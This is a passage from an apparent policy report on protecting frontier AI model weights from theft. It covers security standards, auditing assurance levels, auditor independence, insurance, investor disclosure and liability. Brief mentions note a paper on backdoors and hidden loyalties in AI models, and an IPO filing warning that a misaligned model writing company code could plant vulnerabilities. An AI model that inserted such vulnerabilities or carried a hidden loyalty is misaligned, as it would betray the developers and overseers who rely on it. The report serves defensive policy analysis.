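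The certificates are still useful, since many break-ins start with ordinary lapses such as an old account that nobody closed. But Brundage and colleagues find that conventional security audits are mature and widely used, while the protection of model weights gets much less outside scrutiny. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer product that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certificate that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests keep the results more current, but testing how an agent behaves shows little about who could copy its weights.

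### What a usable standard has to specify

An assessor also needs a security standard to check against. Gekker and colleagues think it has to specify which parts of an AI system need protection, what threatens each part, and how much protection is adequate. They want requirements that an assessor can measure, unlike "adequately protect the weights". A standard for monitoring, for example, should state how quickly the system must detect an intruder, how many false alarms are acceptable, and how much of the network it must cover. RAND's cap on outgoing data is a good model, because anyone with access to the hardware can measure how fast data leaves.

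They also suggest a grid that matches security goals, such as isolation, with components, such as hardware and data, to show where each measure makes sense. Isolating software containers from one another is worthwhile almost everywhere, whereas duplicate hardware may be practical only for critical infrastructure. The standard's writers need help from government agencies and large companies that see real attacks, because public reports describe only a fraction of them.

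No existing standard does all this for frontier developers. NIST, the US standards agency, has general catalogues of security controls and a 2024 guide to developing generative AI securely, and some of this material is reusable. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND included NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent in SL3, and standards for high-impact systems in SL4. But these standards are only part of what each level requires, so a company could meet SP 800-171 in full and still fall short of SL3.

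ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. Their 13 principles range from staff training to the safe disposal of old models and data. Because the requirements apply to AI systems of every kind, including a shop's chatbot, they are a sensible minimum, but meeting them doesn't show whether a developer would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

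The SL5 draft is much more specific about weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it with help from frontier developers and government partners, but so far it is only a partial list for the highest security level.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a June paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, recommends that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards for frontier developers, with three levels, each for a more capable class of attacker. The standards would cover tampering as well as theft. For now, an auditor checking whether a developer had reached SL4 would have to start from RAND's list of controls and use judgement to fill the gaps.

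### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for how outside audits of these developers could work. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, wrote the essay on security doomers and now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so might gain from more auditing.

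The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Security failures include theft of model weights or research, leaks of customer data, and sabotage. Auditors would check a company's conduct against its own claims, the law and the industry's best practice.

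Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of a single product can still mislead. The product might have an excellent login system while the training cluster behind it is poorly guarded, and a thief would target the cluster. The same model may also exist in several versions, including copies in a customer's data centre, and an auditor who sees only the best-protected copy learns little about the risk of theft.

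Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very rough, and the last column shows what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | What auditors can see | What they must take on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | One AI system, which they test by sending it questions, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
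| AAL-2, months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, security documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, several years | Everything, including weights, with continuous monitoring and the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
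| AAL-4, continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and unannounced inspections by independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or break well-studied encryption | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

AALs measure how far others can rely on an audit, while RAND's security levels (SLs) measure how secure a company is. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had reached only SL2.

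Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 may be a reasonable start for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but it is nearly useless for testing whether someone could steal the model, because the auditor mostly sends questions to one system and relies on the company's account of the rest. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect basic security failures from AAL-2 upwards, and to verify every important security measure directly only from AAL-3. The kind of audit needed to show whether a developer could withstand an attack by a state was therefore not yet feasible when they wrote.

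### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

At these levels, auditors must be confident that nobody has hidden anything important from them. That is hard, because a small act can have large consequences. An employee might carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or a company might train a model it never mentions. Auditors could look for hidden training by comparing what the chips did with what the company reported, but the tools for this are immature. Rewarding whistleblowers is simpler, and companies could start doing it now.

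Auditors also need to see the information that a company most wants to protect. Arms inspectors have the same problem when they must confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but it still needs too much computing power to be practical for large systems. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets a company and an evaluator keep their secrets from each other during a test, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

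Finally, auditors have to notice changes as they happen, since an engineer can switch off a safeguard in seconds. Brundage and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside the company with at least as much access as ordinary employees. They also suggest data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. A diode could send agreed readings to the auditor without giving an attacker a way to send commands back. The link would have to carry very little data, or the weights could get out through it.

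### What the proposal asks others to do

Better tools would not be enough, so the proposal gives tasks to governments, companies and funders as well.

| Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers | Fund public studies of how many audits take place and how good they are |
| Policymakers | Create a non-profit body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation |
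| Organisations that evaluate AI | Set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities |
| Policymakers and developers | Protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith from lawsuits and account bans |
| National governments | Decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and require explicit cover from frontier companies that sell to government |
| Policymakers | Require audits in public procurement, especially for health and defence |
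| Philanthropists, governments and AI companies | Fund research to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 practical and affordable |
| The leading developers | Run early trials of AAL-3 and later AAL-4 |

The procurement recommendation could take effect soonest, at least in the United States, because the Pentagon could add a required assurance level to its planned security clause for AI. But this would bind only the Pentagon's suppliers. The overseer of auditors would take longer to set up, but without one, a company could satisfy any audit requirement by hiring the most lenient auditor.

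### When the audited company pays

AI assessors now get most of their funding from philanthropy and the companies they assess. A company that dislikes a harsh report can hire a different assessor next time. Even an assessor with independent funding depends on the developer's goodwill, because it can't examine the next model unless the developer grants access.

Accounting has had this problem for much longer. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen therefore risked losing more than twice its audit fee if it upset Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped to design.

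Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine or ban auditors. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, but the audited company still pays its own auditor.

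Research suggests that the inspections improved audits. Some of the best evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the US, because several countries barred the board's inspectors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, and found no difference in quality before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

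Inspection did not solve the problem, though. In 2023, two decades after the board began work, its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many risky cases. Auditors have also tried to cheat inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because some of its staff had learned from leaks which audits the board would inspect and had corrected the paperwork in advance.

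Inspecting AI auditors would be harder than inspecting financial auditors. False accounts are often discovered when the company runs out of money, and inspectors can then learn what the auditor missed, but a theft of model weights may never be discovered. Inspectors would need another way to tell good AI auditors from bad ones, and Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second team repeat an audit with the same access.

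Independence rules can also be hard to meet in such a small industry. In other fields, auditors often worry about their independence once a single client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay below those limits, a firm needs yearly fees of roughly $7 million to $10 million for a $1 million audit, and $33 million to $50 million for a $5 million audit. The larger range is a lot for a specialist non-profit with a few dozen employees. The limits would push the work towards large accounting and security firms, which have many other clients but less experience of frontier AI.

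### The auditor that the Accord doesn't define

These questions became urgent when six companies agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors. Stan reported that the deadline is the end of December 2026. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The audits could therefore vary widely in quality. A company might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

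She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on auditors' work. Reports should also state what the auditor left out.

Patrick Sullivan, vice president at A-LIGN, another assessment firm, makes a similar complaint in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He calls for rules for auditors and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly.

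Both firms have a commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai's article discloses, and A-LIGN sells SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, according to its staff profile *Patrick Sullivan*. Rules requiring the kind of accreditation such firms already have would bring them customers and might keep out small groups that know more about AI.

A buyer who can't tell a good audit from a bad one has little reason to pay more for the good one, so cheap, lenient auditors get the work. The signatories could fix part of this without a new law by agreeing that nobody may audit controls they helped to design, and by publishing the auditor's name and the scope of the audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of mostly non-profit assessors, already has a standard that requires disclosure of financial ties and forbids payment that depends on the result.

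### Other ways to choose and pay the checkers

Governments could do the checking themselves. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors full-time at each operating reactor, and Gekker and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for continuously testing AI companies' security. They also want government teams to carry out simulated attacks, because officials know from intelligence how foreign spies operate. That knowledge gives governments a major advantage over any private firm in testing whether a developer could withstand an attack by a state.

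Governments struggle to match the industry's salaries, and an inspector who doesn't understand a system has to rely on the company. The US aviation regulator delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Two 737 MAX crashes later killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. AI developers might also hide weaknesses from officials who can take a model off the market.

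A cheaper reform would keep private auditors but stop companies from choosing and paying them. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a regulator or independent body would assign each one an auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For two years, about half of 473 factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

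Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging the security of a computer network. But security auditors have the same reason to please the company that hires them, and repeat checks could work for many security measures, such as approvals for access to model weights.

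A common fund would be affordable. If a dozen developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, the total would be $60 million, about 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue alone. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because the evidence is thin, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards an alternative to companies paying for their own audits. Their AAL-3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

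### Would more auditing help?

Critics of audits worry that companies will learn to pass them without becoming safer. This happened with payment cards, where the retailer Target passed an assessment about two months before thieves broke in. Simulated attacks make this harder, because they can find a way in even when a company's paperwork is correct. Gekker and colleagues also want researchers to test whether different assessors reach the same conclusion about the same company, and whether companies with high scores suffer fewer incidents. The second question will be hard to answer because there are so few companies and many thefts may go unnoticed.

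Too few people are also qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI at the start of 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Most of these evaluations concern how models behave. Many more people know how to test ordinary computer networks, but few of them have examined a frontier developer's training cluster, and many of the experts who have worked on one own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other contributors hold shares if they disclose them.

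Unlike the Pentagon's certification scheme, frontier auditing has to cover only about a dozen companies, so a few good teams could manage if they did little else. Auditors may still turn down the riskiest companies, because a lawsuit over a mistake or an unwelcome finding could ruin a small auditing firm. Legal protection would make auditors more willing to take on these companies, but if it went too far, neither the auditor nor the developer would have to pay for harm caused by problems that a careless audit missed.

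Auditors can also become a route for theft. They carry laptops and talk to colleagues, and one auditor may work for several competing developers, so a spy who recruited that auditor could learn about all of those developers. Audit reports list a developer's weaknesses, so the auditor's files are worth stealing. In 2017 the accounting firm Deloitte disclosed that hackers had got into its email system, which held clients' information.

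Developers can reduce this risk by having auditors work on the company's premises, giving them monitored devices and dividing sensitive information among several people. Gekker and colleagues recommend assessors with security clearances for the most sensitive material, and warn against letting companies use secrecy as a veto. To check who can copy the weights, an auditor has to see the access logs and the network and speak to the people in charge, but doesn't need a copy of the weights, as a thief would.

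## Can insurers, investors and courts make security pay?

An audit has more effect when someone with money at stake acts on it. An insurer can charge a well-protected developer less, investors can pay more for its shares, and a court can make a careless developer pay for the harm that follows a theft. None of them needs a law setting how much security is enough. But they respond only to losses that someone can notice and put a price on, so they can miss some of the harm from stolen model weights.

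### How insurance could improve security

Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example insures itself against its own $100 billion loss, and the premium equals the expected loss. If the insurer can see exactly how good the security is, the premium falls from $20 billion with no extra protection to $6.3 billion once the developer spends $4.3 billion on security. The developer faces the same choice as before and buys the same amount of security. If the insurer can't tell how good the security is and charges a flat premium, the developer has no financial reason to protect itself. Economists call this moral hazard.

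Insurance can therefore improve security only where something else already distorts the company's decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several such distortions, including a company's inability to pay for the harm it might cause, races for market share and founders' overconfidence. An insurer with its own money at risk may judge the danger more soberly. It can leave part of each loss with the company, inspect its defences, require certain practices and refuse claims after gross negligence. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI products, but did the research with other funding.

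An insurer won't charge a developer for harm that the developer doesn't have to pay for. In the worked example, nine tenths of the loss falls on outsiders, so insurance affects that part only if courts or legislators make the developer liable for it.

### Insurers are backing away from AI

Many insurers would currently rather avoid AI risks than manage them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the US market. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Some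 British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

An AI exclusion removes only a few of the claims most businesses might make, but a broad one could remove nearly all of them for a company whose only product is AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If a hacker steals model weights through an ordinary flaw in an office network, lawyers could argue for years over whether the loss arose out of AI.

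A few insurers sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re has covered underperforming models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London. AIUC links its insurance to the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents. Trout favours this kind of arrangement because a product has to pass tests to get cover. But these policies cover product failures, so they do little to protect model weights.

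Insurers also can't assume that their usual checks work for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). That figure probably has little bearing on theft, because encryption and login rules make model weights harder to copy even though they can't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.

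The developers' own insurance looks small. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the company's loss in the worked example.

### What cyber insurance has achieved

Ordinary cyber insurance pays for investigating a breach, restoring systems and settling claims over customer data. It usually doesn't cover the lost value of stolen trade secrets, so it would leave out most of what a developer loses when somebody copies its weights.

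Cyber insurance has improved basic security, at least for a time. When ransomware claims surged, the average US price of cyber cover more than doubled in the year to late 2021, according to the broker Marsh, and insurers began to require multifactor login and offline backups. Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, later compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims. It found that companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were about a sixth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. Such companies tend to be careful in other ways too, so the settings may explain only part of the difference. Prices have fallen since 2023, and insurers find it harder to impose strict requirements when they are competing for customers.

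Insurance has also made it harder to learn from breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks and found that insurers often put lawyers in charge of the response. The lawyers frequently told investigators not to write a full report, because victims of the breach might obtain it and use it in court. This protects the insurer from a claim but leaves it with less data for pricing future policies.

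Insurers are most reluctant to cover attacks by states. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion in 2017 to NotPetya, malicious software that the US and Britain attributed to Russia. Its property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in 2024. Lloyd's now requires its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That exclusion wouldn't cover quietly copying a model, though it might cover a later attack that used the stolen model.

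### Why a rare, enormous loss is hard to insure

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a theft that costs it $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, but the insurer must be able to pay the whole $100 billion at once. If the investors who put up this money want 8% a year for risking it, the insurer has to charge nearly $8 billion more. The premium is then almost $10 billion, about five times the expected loss and more than half of the world's annual spending on cyber insurance.

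Now suppose that 10,000 shops each have a 2% chance of losing $10 million. The expected total loss is again $2 billion. If the losses are independent, the actual total will almost always be between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion, so the insurer needs only a few hundred million dollars in reserve. Frontier AI has only about a dozen developers, and one flaw in shared software could expose several of them in the same week.

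In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic likewise warned prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The industry might also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

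### How nuclear power got its insurance

American power companies had this problem in the 1950s. Insurers together offered $60 million of cover per reactor, far less than a bad accident might cost, and the power companies didn't want to build reactors without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance, provided up to $500 million more in government cover, and capped liability at the total.

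Congress later shifted the cost to the industry. Operators now carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for the rest. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

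Nuclear plants' insurance premiums became linked to safety after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but power company chief executives see one another's. NEIL, an insurer that the plant operators jointly own, covers damage to their own plants and charges more for those with poor grades.

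Embarrassment in front of other executives may have mattered more than the premiums. In 1988 INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the board of the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant, where the regulator had found operators asleep. The company's top two executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The regulator became stricter over the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to INPO and the insurers alone.

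Trout wants something similar for AI. Governments would require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer, ideally one they owned together. They could not use a captive, an insurer that belongs to a single company, because that puts nobody else's money at risk. If 12 developers each pledged $10 billion towards any member's accident, the pool would hold $120 billion. Each developer could then lose $10 billion through a rival's carelessness. That would give it a strong reason to insist on inspections, which voluntary promises between rivals have never done.

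The comparison has weaknesses. Most American power companies served separate regions, so they could share safety methods without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident and how much cover to require. Unlike a reactor accident, a theft of model weights may go undiscovered, so a pool covering such thefts might never pay out. INPO's grades also worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, and Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) doesn't claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

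A liability cap also weakens the incentive to be careful, since the operator owes nothing for damage above the cap. For AI, lawmakers could cap the insurance a developer has to buy without capping its liability.

### What listed companies must tell investors

Investors who expect a costly breach will pay less for a company's shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces its executives' wealth. Investors need information to judge that risk, and since 2023 US securities rules have required companies to disclose two kinds.

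The annual report must describe how the company manages serious cyber risks and who on the board and in management is responsible. The company must also report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect. The attorney general can delay it if it would endanger national security. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) notes that foreign companies listed in the US have similar duties.

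These rules may not survive. In January 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), opened a review meant to limit disclosure to material information (Atkins 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The SEC had not rolled back the cyber rules by then, but lawyers expected milder enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC*. In April five banking and financial associations asked the SEC to repeal or narrow both requirements, arguing in part that no other risk has a detailed disclosure rule, according to the legal site freewritings.law.

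The rules now apply to more of the leading developers than a year ago.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Listed for years, Google through its parent company Alphabet |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Listed since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Filed confidentially in June 2026, expects to be ready to list in 2027 |

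OpenAI has filed confidentially for an IPO (Dina, 2026) and now expects to be ready for it in 2027 (Kitson, 2026). Anthropic offered 956 million new shares at $83 each, worth about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr (2026).

Anthropic's filing contains 69,800 words on risks, against 15,600 in Meta's (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan quotes a warning that Anthropic's models write much of its code and that a misaligned model could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems. Investors can learn from this kind of disclosure what might go wrong but not how likely it is, and a longer list of dangers mostly protects the company from lawsuits. An investor comparing two developers would learn more from a summary of an outside audit.

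### Would investors reward better security?

Share prices usually fall too little after a breach to justify the cost of strong security. The US Council of Economic Advisers found in 2018 that companies lost about 0.8% of their value on average in the week after news of a cyber incident. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, this is $12 billion. In the worked example, the level of security that is best for society costs $13.7 billion and reduces the chance of theft from 6.3% to 2%, so it would save shareholders an expected $500 million. Shareholders might react more strongly to the theft of a company's best model, but only if they heard about it.

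A developer might not even have to tell investors about a theft by a foreign intelligence service. If the developer kept all its customers, it could conclude that the theft wasn't material.

Shareholders who wanted better security might not be able to demand it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. The founders of Google and Meta hold special shares that give them control. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of people its conduct affects. They could therefore justify spending more on security than would be best for shareholders, though the law doesn't set an amount.

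Investors have more power when a company has misled them. People who buy shares in a public offering can generally recover their losses if the prospectus left out or misstated something important, even if the company didn't mean to deceive. In Anthropic's case, they could recover at most the roughly $81 billion they paid, which is far more than any fine for weak security. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit that accused it of hiding a security flaw in its Google+ social network. But these lawsuits, like those under the False Claims Act, pose little risk to a company that admits its weaknesses.

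### Who could sue over a stolen model?

Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers and empty accounts at a bank. The hospital, its patients and the bank could sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care of something dangerous. If the criminals also stole data belonging to the developer's customers, those customers could sue too, usually under a contract or a privacy law.

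The outsiders would first have to show that the stolen model caused the harm. They couldn't tell from a cyberattack which model the criminals had used to plan it, and the developer could reply that the criminals would have managed with a model anyone can download. The developer also holds most of the evidence about the theft.

Then they would have to explain why the developer should pay for somebody else's crime. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else relieves a defendant of responsibility, and in 1998 an appeals court rejected a claim against the makers of fertiliser allegedly used in the Oklahoma City bombing. But a defendant can be liable if the crime was exactly what its precautions should have prevented. In 1943 a federal appeals court held a truck's owner responsible after his driver left the key in the ignition and a thief ran someone over. In 2005 a New York jury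 assigned 68% of the blame for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority, which had ignored warnings about its car park, and 32% to the terrorists. The state's highest court later ruled that the authority was immune as a public body, a defence that a private developer wouldn't have.

The bank would also have trouble because US courts usually don't let plaintiffs who have no contract with the defendant sue for negligence over purely financial losses. Finally, the developer might not be able to pay everything it owed.

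Together, these obstacles make the threat of a lawsuit weak. If there is a 50% chance that anyone discovers the theft, a 40% chance that victims can then trace their harm to the stolen model, and a 25% chance that the court then blames the developer, victims have a 5% chance of recovering damages. The table applies this 5% chance to the worked example, where outsiders lose $900 billion.

| Rule | Chance that outsiders recover | Loss the company counts | Security it buys | Remaining risk |
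|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | 0% | $100 billion | $4.3 billion | 6.3% |
| Negligence | 5% | $145 billion | $5.6 billion | 5.3% |
| Strict liability | 20% | $280 billion | $8.6 billion | 3.8% |
| Outsiders always recover | 100% | $1,000 billion | $18 billion | 2% |

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Victims would no longer have to argue about what "reasonable" security is. To cover the table's third row, the rule must also hold the developer responsible when the immediate cause of the harm is a crime.

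At least one court has held companies liable for damage caused by thieves. In the 1970s, thieves in Alaska blew up an explosives storage site to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The state's supreme court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable, reasoning that it was not so extraordinary for thieves to destroy the evidence. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed treating the development of advanced AI as a similarly dangerous activity. He would also let courts award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, so that a company pays for the risk before a catastrophe can put it out of business.

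The EU has made software producers strictly liable for defects. Its new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover injuries and damage to private property, and don't reduce the producer's liability when a hacker exploits the defect. But a producer can escape liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, so the rules probably don't cover a stolen copy.

The most serious objection to strict liability is that it could discourage developers from looking for thefts. A developer with detailed access logs might discover a theft and owe hundreds of billions of dollars, while one without logs might never learn of the theft, so lawmakers would have to require logs separately. Strict liability that covered only stolen weights would also favour companies that publish their weights, as export controls do. Weil's extra damages would require judges to estimate the probability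 of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it has met a recognised standard. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against certain claims over data breaches if they follow a framework such as NIST's, and several other states have similar laws. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given a legal defence to AI developers that earned a certificate from a private body approved by the state, but it did not pass.

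A safe harbour, which frees a company from claims by outsiders if it meets a security standard, can produce more security than the lawsuits it replaces. Under the negligence rule in the table, the company's total cost, including the remaining risk, is $13.2 billion. With a safe harbour, it would accept a standard that required up to $9.9 billion of spending, because its total cost would be no higher than that. Spending $9.9 billion would reduce the remaining risk to 3.4%, lower than under strict liability. But if the standard required only $3 billion, the company would go back to spending $4.3 billion, which meets the standard but is less than it would spend with no safe harbour.

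The effect of a safe harbour therefore depends on how demanding its standard is, and companies would lobby for an easy one. No complete standard exists yet for the higher security levels. People harmed by a security failure at a developer that met the standard would also go uncompensated. Florida's governor vetoed a safe harbour for data breaches in 2024, objecting that it could leave consumers without adequate recourse. Lawmakers could compromise by protecting compliant developers only from punitive damages, as Connecticut does for data breaches, or by requiring insurance that pays victims regardless of fault.

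### Which losses remain out of reach

| Loss after a theft | Insurers | Investors | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data and the cost of repairs | Routinely cover it, up to a limit | React if it is large | Hear claims under contracts and privacy laws |
| The developer's lead over its rivals | Usually exclude it | React if they learn of the theft | Can punish a thief within their reach |
| Crimes against outsiders with the stolen model | Cover it only if the developer is liable | Care only about what the developer must pay | Could hold the developer liable, with difficulty |
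| Secret use by a foreign state | Receive no claim | See nothing | Have no plaintiff who knows of the harm |
| A catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth | Lack the capacity | Can lose only the value of their shares | Cannot collect the full amount |

Insurers, investors and courts can do most about the losses in the first row, many of which SL2 or SL3 already prevents. Legislators could extend their influence to the losses in the third row by making developers liable and requiring them to insure. Compulsory insurance would also provide some money for victims of a catastrophe. Even a perfect liability law would have little effect on secret use by a foreign state, the loss that SL4 and SL5 are meant to prevent, because nobody would know to file a claim.

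## Who should pay for protection against states?

Insurers and courts can do little to make developers pay for protection against foreign spies, so governments have to decide who pays. Perhaps developers should pay, as a bank pays for its own vault, because they create and profit from what the spies want to steal. The argument for public funding is that a bank isn't expected to hold off a foreign army. Taxpayers fund the armed forces and counterintelligence because the whole country benefits, and Arnold calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state.

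### How nuclear law divides the duty

American nuclear plants have had this problem for decades, since private companies own most of them and an attack could harm many other people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) doesn't require a company applying to build and run a reactor to include measures specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from a time when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, according to the commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

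A plant's own guards must still be able to defeat any attack up to the "design basis threat", which the commission defines by what the attackers can do, regardless of who sent them. Since 2007 this threat has included several groups attacking from different directions, attackers willing to die, help from insiders, bombs in vehicles or boats, and cyberattacks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to defend only against attacks that a private security force can reasonably be expected to handle. Guards can't legally use the military's most powerful weapons, so the commission thinks it would be unreasonable to make plants repel attackers whom only those weapons could stop. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the commission also leaves active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal bodies. The commission says cost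 doesn't set the limit, because the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate.

The consumer group Public Citizen argued in court that the limit should not depend on what private guards can manage. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2009, but the objection is serious. Terrorists won't limit themselves to weapons that guards with rifles can stop, so the rule protects the public only if somebody else can stop the stronger attacks.

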